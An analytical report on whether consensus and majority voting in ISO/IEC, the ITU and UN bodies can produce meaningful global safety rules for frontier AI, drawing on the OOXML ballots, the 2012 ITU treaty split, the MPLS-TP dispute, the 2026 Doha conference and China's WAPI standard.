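# Consensus voting among national bodies as a way to make global AI safety rules

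## How one-country-one-vote bodies decide, and what frontier AI asks of them

Consensus voting among national bodies is a common way for countries to agree on technical standards and some kinds of international law. Each country has one vote, whatever its size or the strength of its industry, and members seek general agreement before, or instead of, counting votes. Countries settled the dimensions of shipping containers and the numbering of international telephone calls this way. The organisations that set these standards now also work on artificial intelligence, and using them to write global safety rules is appealing because nearly every country already belongs.

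Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, comes from companies in very few countries, mainly the United States and China. Each of those two countries has one vote in a body of 40 or 190 members. In some forums the other members can pass a rule over their objection, and in others either country can block a rule alone. Neither passing nor blocking a rule determines whether a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou will change what it does.

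### Who holds each country's vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, do much of their digital work together. ISO covers most industries, and IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Their committee on AI is part of JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one per country, and these are often standards institutes rather than ministries. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit organisation, while its Chinese counterpart, the Standardization Administration of China, is a government agency. According to ISO, ANSI also provides the secretariat of the AI committee, though ISO/IEC rules oblige a secretariat to set aside its national position.

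A national body reaches its position through a committee at home, where companies usually sit beside public agencies. NIST (2008), the US government's measurement and standards institute, described one contested ballot in which eleven members of the American committee voted yes, four voted no, one abstained and one did not vote. NIST voted yes, but it had only one of the committee's seventeen votes on the US position.

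Governments themselves vote in the other two settings. Companies can join the technical groups of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, but only member states vote at its treaty conferences. The UN's own forums for making rules include the General Assembly, the working groups it sets up, and standing bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament. Diplomats speak and vote there on instructions from their capitals. A software company that wants to influence an ISO ballot can join the national committee and vote there, but at the UN it has to persuade a government.

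### Three decision rules

ISO and IEC seek consensus before they hold a ballot. Experts in a working group write a draft, the committee circulates it for at least eight weeks of comments, and the committee's chair then judges whether there is consensus. ISO/IEC (2026), the current edition of their Directives, defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but may record it and proceed, because such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting can be enough to move the draft forward.

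The draft then goes to all national bodies for a twelve-week vote, and usually to a further six-week vote if the committee makes technical changes. Participating members have undertaken to vote and contribute in the committee. Observing members may follow and comment, and they may vote at these late stages too, as may countries with no role in the committee at all. A draft passes if it meets two conditions:

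- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, from whatever national body, are negative.

ISO and IEC exclude abstentions from both counts. They also exclude negative votes submitted without technical comments, so a country cannot oppose a draft simply because it dislikes the project.

Suppose that 36 participating members vote for or against a draft and nobody else votes. The draft can meet the two-thirds condition with up to twelve negative votes, but the one-quarter condition with no more than nine, so the one-quarter condition is stricter. If only the United States and China vote no, the draft passes with 94% in favour. Blocking it takes ten negative votes, or 28%, so the United States and China would need eight allies.

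That number depends on turnout. If twelve other national bodies also vote, all in favour, the total rises to 48, and objectors among the participating members need thirteen votes to exceed a quarter of it. With thirteen objections, the draft fails the two-thirds condition as well. Other national bodies can block a draft even when every participating member supports it. If all 36 participating members vote yes and thirteen other bodies vote no, the negative share is 27% and the draft fails.

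Majority voting among states is simpler. Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member of the General Assembly one vote. Important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and others need a simple majority. If all 193 members vote on an important question, 65 must vote against it to block it. ITU treaty conferences decide by a majority of the delegations present and voting, though in practice delegates avoid votes where they can. The ITU is stricter about technical recommendations with policy or regulatory implications, which pass only if no member state at the approving meeting opposes them.

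Under strict consensus, one state's formal objection blocks any decision, so the United States, China or any other member can stop a text alone. The Conference on Disarmament works this way, and so do meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states discuss autonomous weapons. Strict consensus is a little weaker than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through.

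The nuclear test ban treaty was considered under both rules. In August 1996 India refused to join a consensus on the draft in the Conference on Disarmament, so the Conference could not adopt it. Australia and other supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to three. Taking a proposal to whichever body is most likely to approve it is called forum shopping. Here it produced a treaty, but India did not sign it and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

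India was within its rights, since a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a customer writes them into a contract. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, but Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point to broad exceptions for standards that a government considers ineffective or inappropriate for its aims. So in all these forums, a majority that outvotes a state gains no power to make it comply.

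### The OOXML ballots of 2007 and 2008

A dispute over a file format severely tested the ISO/IEC rules in public. Office Open XML, or OOXML, is Microsoft's format for word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft took it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1 under a "fast track" for standards that industry had already written. A rival, the OpenDocument Format, was already an ISO standard, and IBM and other companies campaigned against a second one.

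The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007 and failed on both conditions. According to ISO's announcement, preserved in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), 53% of participating members were in favour and 26% of all votes were negative. One fewer negative vote would have met the second condition by bringing the negative share down to exactly a quarter.

National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments with their votes, and in February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to address them. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues. The delegates discussed those that national bodies considered most important and settled the rest by vote. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for the proposal to pass. ISO (2008) announced that 75% of participating members' votes were now positive and only 14% of all votes were negative.

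| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participating members: yes / no / abstain | 17 / 15 / 9 | 24 / 8 / 9 |
| In favour (at least 66.7% needed) | 53% | 75% |
| All national bodies: yes / no / abstain | 51 / 18 / 18 | 61 / 10 / 16 |
| Negative (25% at most) | 26% | 14% |
| Result | failed | passed |

The counts behind the percentages come partly from *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML*, a September 2007 post on the standards site ConsortiumInfo, which gives the participating members' votes in the first ballot. Effi (2008), a Finnish digital-rights group, gives the totals for the second. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* lists the participating members that voted no or abstained in 2008. Subtracting those from the 41 participating members leaves 24 in favour, which matches ISO's 75%.

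China was among the eight that voted no in 2008, along with India, Canada and South Africa. The United States voted yes. China therefore lost an ordinary ISO/IEC ballot despite its size and large software industry. The vote was not especially close, since three of the 24 supporters would have had to switch to no to change the result. The nine abstentions, which included France, Italy and Australia, also mattered, because the draft would have fallen below two-thirds if five of them had been no votes.

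More troubling, eleven countries moved up from observing to participating status before the first ballot, which made their votes count towards the two-thirds condition. Nine of them voted yes, one voted no and one abstained, according to the ConsortiumInfo post, whose author had predicted this and suspected that Microsoft had urged it. Without those eleven, the participating members would have split eight to fourteen, with 36% in favour instead of 53%. The pattern is lopsided enough to suggest a campaign, though the vote counts alone cannot show who ran it. Effi also found that countries with more perceived corruption were more likely to vote yes in 2007, but the correlation was gone by 2008, so it is weak evidence.

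Something similar happened inside national committees. *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (The Local, 2007) reported that more than 20 companies, many with links to Microsoft, joined the Swedish standards institute's working group in the days before it voted, some at the start of the meeting itself. The group then backed OOXML by 25 votes to six with three abstentions, according to *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (The Register, 2007). People who had followed the work had expected a defeat. A Microsoft employee had emailed partner companies to say that they were expected to join and vote yes, and had mentioned marketing help in return.

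Microsoft did not deny the email. In *Open XML*, its blog post about the Swedish vote, it said that the email went to two recipients, that the employee withdrew the offer within hours, and that IBM had been calling many of the same firms to ask for the opposite vote. The Swedish institute confirmed that both sides had joined late and that its rules allowed this. It then voided the result on a procedural ground, and Sweden abstained.

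Whichever account of the motives is right, joining was cheap. A small company paid 17,000 kronor in total, so twenty could join for less than $50,000 combined. That bought a majority in one national committee, whose vote counted as much as China's.

The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. To proceed, an appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the members of the ISO and IEC management boards, and none of the four got it. ISO and IEC announced this on 15 August 2008 in a release reproduced in another ConsortiumInfo post, *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals*. The approval stood, but the next month government officials from six developing countries, including Brazil and South Africa, declared that they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use.

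The same thing would be only partly possible now. ISO (2026) told its members in May that new Directives would apply from 5 October 2026 and replace the fast track. Under them, an outside organisation needs a two-thirds vote of a committee's participating members to become a recognised submitter, and another to start the adoption of a particular document. If the main ballot then fails, as it did for OOXML in September 2007, the adoption ends and the document can continue only as an ordinary project, which closes the route by which OOXML recovered. However, ISO/IEC still let a national body change its status in a committee "at any time". A country that upgrades for one ballot and then stops voting will lose its new status, but only after that ballot. Each country also still decides who may join its national committee.

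### Why companies follow some standards and ignore others

Unlike an AI safety rule, OOXML had a powerful company pushing for it. Microsoft spent well over a year trying to get its format approved as an ISO standard, because a file format is worth more to its owner when governments and other software makers accept it.

Standards of this kind, called coordination standards, make products work together, so firms gain by following them. Roberts and Ziosi use the example of railway gauge. Trains can't run the length of a line built with two track widths, so railway companies don't need to be forced to agree on one. They also include standard contracts and licences, which save both parties from negotiating from scratch. The industry writes such standards largely of its own accord.

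An externality standard limits harm to others, such as pollution. The firm bears the cost of compliance while other people receive most of the benefit, so firms usually need outside pressure to comply. Legislators can refer to a standard in a statute, which makes following it either a legal duty or a convenient way to prove that a legal duty has been met. Large customers can demand certification from their suppliers, and concern for reputation helps a little. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that customers will put enough pressure on AI developers, because buyers of general-purpose models are scattered across every sector and none has as much leverage over developers as a dominant retailer has over its suppliers.

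Most of what people mean by AI safety concerns externalities rather than coordination. A requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or to hold it back if the tests go badly, delays the developer and may erase any lead it has over competitors. Frontier AI has comparatively little need for coordination standards, because one company's model does not have to fit another's the way rails do.

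Outvoting a country also has different effects for the two kinds of standard. When a majority adopts a coordination standard over China's objection, Chinese firms may follow it anyway to sell abroad, and if they do not, they bear most of the loss themselves. With an externality standard, the outvoted country may be the one whose companies cause the risk, and its refusal to follow the standard then removes most of the benefit for everyone else. The OOXML ballots are therefore good evidence that ISO and IEC can outvote a major power, but not that doing so would make AI safer.

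Even for a coordination standard, adoption does not guarantee compliance. Microsoft had campaigned for OOXML, the standard that ISO and IEC approved in 2008. *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* noted that the text had changed so much during the process that Microsoft's current product, Office 2007, did not match it.

### Few developers, many voters

The World Internet Conference, a body based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026 with Chinese and foreign contributors. The report defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology does. At the end of 2026, only a handful of companies are past that boundary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, have the strongest public models, and the best models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and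 Alibaba.

JTC 1 had 41 participating members at the time of the OOXML ballots, in which national bodies from 104 countries could vote. The UN has 193 members. The United States and China together account for about 5% of those 41 participating members and 1% of the UN's members. Nearly all the other voters would be making rules for companies that they do not host and cannot inspect. Few countries have well-developed institutions of their own for overseeing AI. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of them, so seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for things like controlling deployment or reporting incidents.

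This makes the number of votes in favour a bad measure of success, though the other votes still have value. People everywhere bear the risks of frontier AI, which is a decent argument for giving every country a say, and a country without a developer may still have a market that developers want to sell in. A better measure is whether the result is a meaningful rule, and four tests distinguish such a rule from a text that is merely popular.

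The rule has to require or forbid **specific conduct** by a developer. "Evaluate a model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it, and withhold it if that ability exceeds a stated level" would qualify. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague, since every company believes it already does.

The rule has to **reach** the developers of frontier AI. It can bind them by law, be a condition of a market or contract they care about, or be something they adopt voluntarily. A rule that governs only companies far behind the frontier may do good, but it doesn't meet this requirement.

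A rule has to be ready in time to affect the systems it was meant for. The new Directives give an ISO/IEC project 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, after which ISO will cancel it automatically. A project that begins in December 2026 could therefore finish in December 2029, or a year later with the extension, and still be on schedule. OOXML took 20 months from submission to the rejection of the appeals, even though it followed an accelerated route and started from a finished text.

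Someone other than the developer has to be able to check whether the developer complied. This is harder for a training run inside a data centre than for a file format, which anyone with a copy of the software can examine. The World Internet Conference also found that most of its 24 countries were weaker in verification, among other areas.

The tests conflict, and the voting rule affects which of them a text is likely to fail. Under strict consensus, the United States and China must both at least tolerate the text, which helps with reach, but either can insist on vaguer wording in exchange for not objecting. Under majority voting, the majority can keep the wording specific and pass it over American and Chinese objections, but then needs another way to reach those countries' companies. The ISO/IEC ballot lies between the two, with a long search for agreement before a vote that no single country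 can block.

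## Votes on telecommunications at the ITU, from the 2012 treaty to AI in 2026

In 2012 a majority of the ITU's member states outvoted the United States, whose companies dominated the internet. They disagreed about whether a body of governments should make rules for a technology that private companies and engineers, many of them American, had largely built. This makes the vote a closer precedent for frontier AI than the dispute over OOXML, a file format. The outvoted states also refused to accept the result, which no national body did over OOXML, and the treaty has existed in two versions ever since.

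### The Dubai conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a short treaty on how telephone networks in different countries connect and how their operators pay each other. Governments wrote them in Melbourne in 1988, when most countries had a single state-owned telephone company. In 2006 the ITU's members adopted Resolution 146, which scheduled a World Conference on International Telecommunications for 2012 to revise the treaty. Delegations from 151 states met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December. Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's secretary-general, had promised that they would decide by consensus and not need to vote.

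Russia made the most ambitious proposal, which would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including the assignment of its names and addresses. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinated the assignment of names and addresses under a contract with the US government. China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several other states joined Russia in a common draft. The draft leaked on 8 December, and its sponsors withdrew it two days later.

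European telephone companies wanted the sender of internet traffic to pay the networks that carried it, which would have moved money from companies like Google to the operators. This proposal also failed. Delegates also argued over which companies the treaty would cover. Some wanted it to apply to "operating agencies", a term broad enough to include almost anyone running a network, while the United States wanted only traditional carriers serving the public. The delegates settled on "authorized operating agencies", which is narrower but leaves each government some room to decide whom it has authorised.

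The two sides were further apart on spam and security than the eventual wording suggests. African states wanted a clause against spam, which used up their scarce, expensive bandwidth. The American delegation replied that spam is a form of content, so a treaty clause against it would give governments an excuse to inspect and block other messages. The delegation had similar worries about a clause on network security.

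The final treaty included both clauses in a mild form. States "should endeavour" to prevent the spread of unsolicited bulk messages, and they commit to trying to keep international networks secure and robust. Another sentence excludes content from the treaty's scope. The articles do not mention the internet because the delegates had moved that subject to a non-binding resolution. The resolution supported an active role for the ITU and repeated an older UN formula that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance.

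Consensus broke down over this resolution. In the early hours of 13 December, the conference's chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked delegations to raise their nameplates so he could gauge opinion in the room. He saw more support than opposition and declared the resolution adopted. Spain's delegate asked whether that had been a vote, and Al Ghanim said it had not.

Delegates held an actual vote that evening, on the preamble. They had already accepted a sentence committing states to respect human rights when applying the treaty. A group of African states wanted to add another, recognising the right of states, rather than people, to access international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions, such as Sudan and Cuba, had an obvious interest in it. Iran called for a vote, and the sentence passed by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The United States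 then announced it would not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others soon did the same.

Of the 144 states entitled to sign the treaty, 89 did so at the conference and 55 did not. Russia, China, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Indonesia and Nigeria signed. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, India, Kenya and every member of the European Union did not sign.

The majority had 70% of the votes cast, so even a two-thirds requirement would not have stopped it. But it had already compromised on the text, giving up specific wording in a failed attempt to reach consensus. The Russian draft and the operators' payment scheme had been dropped, and the remaining provisions on spam and security committed states to little more than trying to address them.

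The American objections make more sense if they were about what the ITU might do next. A state that hosts an industry can reject a nearly harmless clause because accepting it would concede that an international body may regulate that industry. Weakening the text further does little to answer this objection, and the leading AI states could raise it against even a very modest safety treaty.

### One treaty in two versions

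The revised treaty took effect on 1 January 2015, but only for states that accepted it. The 2012 text governs relations between two states that have both accepted it, such as Russia and China. If only one has, as with China and Germany, the 1988 text still applies between them because it is the latest version both have agreed to.

Having two versions of the treaty in force has done little damage to the telephone system. Most operators now settle their accounts through commercial contracts, and they have good reason to keep connecting calls whichever version their governments prefer. Two versions of a rule on dangerous AI would be far worse, because the country that kept the older, weaker one could be where the models are built.

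The ITU's members have since spent about a decade reviewing the treaty without settling what to do about it. They revised Resolution 146 to set up an expert group, open to all member states, to examine whether the regulations needed another revision. After it reported, before the 2018 plenipotentiary conference, the members set up a second group, which reported before the 2022 conference and was followed by yet another review. Both groups recorded but did not resolve a disagreement between Russia and many Arab and African governments, which saw a need for an updated treaty, and the United States and European governments, which thought the market had made most of the treaty unnecessary.

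A third group's final report was on the agenda of the *Inaugural Plenary Meeting* (2026) of the ITU Council, the elected states that supervise the organisation between conferences. The report did not settle the matter either. African countries submitted an amendment to Resolution 146 on 7 November, two days before the next conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*.

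### Two maintenance standards for the same networks

In November 2012, days before the treaty conference and in the same city, the ITU's member states approved a technical standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had opposed for years. The IETF writes most of the internet's core standards. Engineers take part as individuals, no country has a vote, and working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes.

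The dispute concerned Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS), a method that the IETF had developed for moving data across large networks. Each packet carries a short label that routers use to decide where to send it. In the mid-2000s the ITU began to design a variant for transport networks, the high-capacity links that carry operators' traffic over long distances. IETF engineers warned that equipment built for one version could misread packets from the other. In 2008 the two organisations agreed that the IETF would write a single transport version, known as MPLS-TP, and that the ITU would base its recommendations on it.

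The agreement between the ITU and the IETF held until they came to maintenance functions, the messages that equipment sends to check that a path is working and to locate faults. The IETF wanted to extend the tools that MPLS networks already used. China Mobile, Huawei and some European companies preferred tools adapted from Ethernet, which operators had already begun to install. In February 2011 an ITU study group put the Ethernet-based design forward for approval. It stalled that December under the ITU's no-objection rule, so it went to the organisation's standardisation assembly in Dubai. The assembly approved both designs, the Ethernet-based one as Recommendation G.8113.1 and the IETF-based one as G.8113.2.

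Here a body of governments ended a dispute between two groups of companies and engineers by giving each side a standard. The two standards don't work together. A device that supports only one cannot interpret the other's maintenance messages, so an operator has to choose between them or pay for equipment that supports both. The purpose of a coordination standard is to avoid that cost.

The decision had some merit, because operators such as China Mobile had already bought a great deal of Ethernet-based equipment and now had a published standard to buy against. The IETF's preferred answer would have left them with large networks that matched no standard. The IETF had no vote, but it still had some power over the outcome, because routers could recognise the ITU's maintenance messages only if the messages carried an identifying number from a range that the IETF controlled. The IETF assigned one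 in 2012 despite its objections to the design. Had it refused, the governments' approval would have been much less useful, since anyone using the standard would have had to borrow a number and risk a clash with other equipment.

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry brought the ITU a larger proposal, "New IP", for a new set of protocols to replace or supplement the ones that carry all internet traffic. They argued that the existing protocols could not support future uses such as holographic communication or remote surgery. The IETF answered that engineers could extend the existing protocols to meet those needs, and critics in Europe and the United States feared that the design would give governments more control over users. ITU study groups did not adopt New IP as a programme of work, although some of its ideas came back under other names. Nobody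 was using New IP, whereas operators had already installed equipment for MPLS-TP and wanted a standard for it.

### What governments agreed in Doha

The ITU's highest body is its Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to elect officials, set priorities and revise resolutions. The latest ran from 9 to 27 November 2026 in Doha. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported the day after it closed that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 of them, or 88%, signed the Final Acts. In Dubai in 2012, 62% of the states entitled to sign did so. Some delegations may have left Doha early or lacked the authority to sign, so the 21 that didn't sign did not necessarily object.

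The states were signing different kinds of text, which explains part of the difference. The Dubai text was a revised treaty on how countries and their operators should behave. The Doha decisions mostly direct the work of the ITU itself, and a government that dislikes the work programme does not have to change anything at home.

Governments submitted proposals on internet-based networks, the security of the domain name system, internet identifiers and the economics of interconnection, nearly the same topics that had divided them in 2012. Some wanted to reopen negotiations on the 2012 treaty, while others wanted to end the reviews permanently. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF, opposed new negotiations, citing the split in Dubai.

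The European Union's governments had taken the same side in June. In their agreed negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026), they rejected both another world conference on the treaty and a comprehensive revision of it. The United States was at least as cautious about the ITU's basic texts, and in *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) it asked for no change to any part of the constitution or convention.

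The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how delegates had resolved the treaty proposals. It posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users can open them. The members probably did not call a new treaty conference, because that decision would have been among the biggest results of the three weeks, and it would be strange for the ITU to omit it from its own list of achievements. It is still not public whether the members ended the review or began a fourth review.

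### The resolution on AI

Resolution 214, the ITU's main mandate for work on AI, has been narrow from the start. ITU members adopted it in Bucharest in 2022 under the title *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). They tasked the organisation, "within its mandate and core competencies", with continuing its studies, information-sharing and training on AI that makes telecommunications more efficient, and with encouraging networks on which others can deploy AI.

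The rest of the resolution concerns how the ITU organises itself. ITU officials must coordinate the work, cooperate with other UN agencies and report on progress every year. The resolution invites governments, companies and universities to share experience and join discussions. It does not require developers to test, disclose or withhold anything. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear, and the closest reference is to opportunities and challenges.

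The United States helped write these limits. *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), which Canada and the United States submitted in September 2022, was one of the two drafts behind the resolution, and its title already tied AI to telecommunications. European governments submitted the other draft. Two years later, *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), from Australia, Canada and the United States, proposed a similar resolution for the ITU's standards arm, again restricted to AI "in support of telecommunications/ICTs". A country can benefit from offering the first draft when it expects a body to take up a subject anyway.

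By 2026 the American position had hardened. On 25 October the United States filed an addendum proposing to rewrite Resolution 214. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant who wanted to keep the resolution, wrote in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* that the addendum would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

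Five other proposals to change the resolution came from African states, European administrations, Australia, the Arab states, and China together with India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski called them modest. If he is right, no government at Doha, including China's, tried to make Resolution 214 a means of regulating frontier developers, so the US proposal would have ruled out a role that nobody was seriously proposing for the ITU. The European Union also wanted the ITU to stay within its mandate on AI, although it supported the ITU's work with other UN agencies on trustworthy uses of AI.

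The published outcome looks like a continuation of the 2022 approach with somewhat more ambition. Arete News, in *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026), reported that governments had agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI. The agreed priorities appear in more detail in an article by Gibson (2026), *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. On AI there are three:

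- promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI;
- supporting international AI standards and best practices that make communication technologies more efficient and resilient;
- helping developing countries to build the skills they need to benefit from AI.

The summary refers to AI, not superintelligence, which suggests that the United States failed to change the term. It also leaves out governance, regulation and ethics, so the United States may have got some of what it wanted on those, or the other members may never have pressed for them. The wording of the revised resolution would settle this, but the public cannot open the Final Acts that contain it.

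Even on a generous reading, none of these three priorities covers what a frontier developer does during training or its decision to release a model. "Secure" in this context usually means protected against attackers, and a model can be well protected against attackers and still help a user design a pathogen. "Interoperable" means that products work together. Both words describe how people use AI once a company has built it.

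### Where ITU standards come closest to frontier AI

Besides resolutions, the ITU produces technical recommendations. Its study groups write them all year round, and AI has become a large part of their work. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) gives a total of more than 470 AI standards and related publications. That total includes unfinished work and documents that are not standards, so there are fewer rules that anyone could follow today.

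Most of the ITU's AI standards apply AI to its traditional business. Study groups have worked on using machine learning to predict call quality, optimise mobile networks, monitor the radio spectrum and compress images. A typical example is Recommendation Q.4081, approved in January 2026. According to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*, it sets out how operators should monitor the AI systems that manage traffic and detect faults in their networks. These systems need monitoring because they learn from past data and can become less accurate as conditions change. The standard is useful and specific enough for someone to check compliance, but it covers a telephone company's traffic-management software, not a general-purpose model from Anthropic or DeepSeek.

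Some ITU work is relevant to frontier developers, which sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An ITU study group on security is writing standards for agents that cover security threats, trust frameworks and ways to establish an agent's identity. Another group is working on how agents communicate. An agent that books travel or moves money has to use other companies' systems. If banks and airlines came to expect a standard form of identification from agents, developers would have a commercial reason to provide it.

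Such a standard could improve safety somewhat, because misuse is easier to investigate when an agent's actions can be traced to whoever is responsible for it. It would not limit how capable or dangerous the underlying model could be. Companies have also already built products on other protocols, including one Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and one Google published in 2025 for communication between agents. These companies have the same reason to resist a different ITU design that China Mobile had to defend its Ethernet-based equipment, and two incompatible sets of standards are a realistic outcome here too.

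The ITU has shown a little interest in more advanced systems. A group of its academic advisers is preparing a report whose topics include artificial general intelligence, and the ITU shares the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. It also issued a joint statement with ISO and IEC on AI standards. These activities may inform governments, but they do not bind developers.

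Much of the ITU's other AI work is training and events, where its universal membership is an advantage. Its 2025 AI for Good summit and a companion meeting drew more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries, and people from 33 countries attended the launch of a course on governing AI that October. Officials who understand the technology can better write national rules or negotiate over those written by others. But the effect on frontier developers is indirect and slow. Member states will not have another regular opportunity to revise the ITU's mandate on AI until 2030.

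## Security standards from China and the United States that ISO/IEC members rejected

ISO and IEC members have twice refused to endorse a security technology that a major power had designed and wanted as an international standard. In 2006 they voted down WAPI, China's system for protecting wireless networks. In 2018 they abandoned work on Simon and Speck, two encryption methods from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In both cases the country was asking for approval, which the other members could withhold. Neither country faced an attempt to regulate it, which is what the United States had feared in Dubai.

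### China's wireless mandate

Early Wi-Fi equipment protected data with a method called WEP, whose flaws let eavesdroppers read the traffic. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional association whose 802.11 working group writes the Wi-Fi standards, developed a replacement called 802.11i and approved it in June 2004. IWNCOMM, a private company in Xi'an, had developed another replacement, called WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI).

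In November 2003 China's Ministry of Information Industry declared WEP inadequate and announced that wireless products sold in China would have to use WAPI. The rule took effect on 1 December, but companies had until 1 June 2004 to comply, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin.

The ministry was right about WEP, but its remedy put foreign companies at a disadvantage. WAPI scrambled data with a cipher that China had not published, so a foreign manufacturer had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, some of them its competitors, according to Ellinger (2006). The president of ITI, an American technology trade group, called this "unacceptable" in Internet News' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI*.

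The US government raised the complaint in trade talks. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), China agreed in April 2004 to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in response to comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies. American pressure therefore helped send WAPI to ISO. China also had its own reason to submit WAPI, since a new mandate would have been easier to defend under World Trade Organization rules if WAPI had become an international standard.

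### The rival ballots of 2005 and 2006

China submitted WAPI to the JTC 1 fast track, where 802.11i was also a candidate. ISO then moved WAPI to a slower route on a procedural ground. InformationWeek reported that Chinese delegates at a February 2005 meeting in Sulzbach, Germany, disputed who had the authority to do that and walked out.

They had reason to complain, because the change would have let 802.11i reach a vote first. After several months of talks, ISO and IEC put both proposals to a vote at the same time, from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006. The WAPI draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), sets the same two conditions that OOXML failed to meet the following year, one of which is support from 75% of all votes cast.

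The IEEE group campaigned against WAPI while the ballots were open. In comments on the draft, the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2005) argued that the WAPI and 802.11i texts contradicted each other, so national bodies could approve at most one. It also objected that nobody could build compatible products from a draft that left out the cipher, and that thousands of language errors made parts of the text impossible to interpret. Its commercial argument was that about 250,000 new devices using 802.11i were going into service every day. Adoption isn't evidence of better security, but it mattered a great deal for a coordination standard.

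WAPI failed with eight votes in favour and 17 against (32% approval), and 802.11i passed with 24 in favour and three against (89%), according to ISO figures in IT World Canada. To reach 75%, WAPI would have needed 11 of its 17 opponents to switch sides. At least five of WAPI's eight supporters did not oppose 802.11i, since only three national bodies voted against it. They may have wanted WAPI as an additional option. Many members also asked the two sides to harmonise their designs, InformationWeek reported, but their comments criticised WAPI's closed development and undisclosed algorithms. China released the cipher in January 2006, while the ballots were still open, and Johnston (2006) noted on a cryptography mailing list that it had been published in Chinese, but the draft under vote still omitted it.

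In a letter of 23 February, China's national body accused the IEEE of breaking ISO rules by circulating documents against WAPI and asking members to vote no. After WAPI was defeated, the Chinese industry group behind it alleged a conspiracy between the IEEE and Intel, the American chipmaker, and said it had 49 pieces of evidence. According to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*, ISO agreed to investigate.

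Some national bodies complained of intense lobbying during the ballot, though the IEEE denied any impropriety. Lobbying probably doesn't explain such a wide defeat. The IEEE had an interest in the result, but anyone reading the draft could confirm that the cipher was missing.

Delegates met in Prague in June 2006 to discuss the ballots. China's delegation walked out on the first day, blaming an "extremely unfair atmosphere" (Hawke, 2006, *China Walks Out of Encryption Meeting*, Associated Press). ISO and IEC published 802.11i that year and formally deleted the WAPI project in April 2007.

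### A second attempt, and WAPI at home

*The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), by China's national body, proposed WAPI again, this time as a stand-alone standard that would leave the existing Wi-Fi text unchanged. The IEEE had argued that only its own engineers had the "organizational memory" to revise Wi-Fi standards. China replied that the national bodies represented countries with millions of technical experts, and that the IEEE could share what it knew. Governments and engineers had a similar argument at the ITU over MPLS-TP, about whether the people who built a technology should control changes to it.

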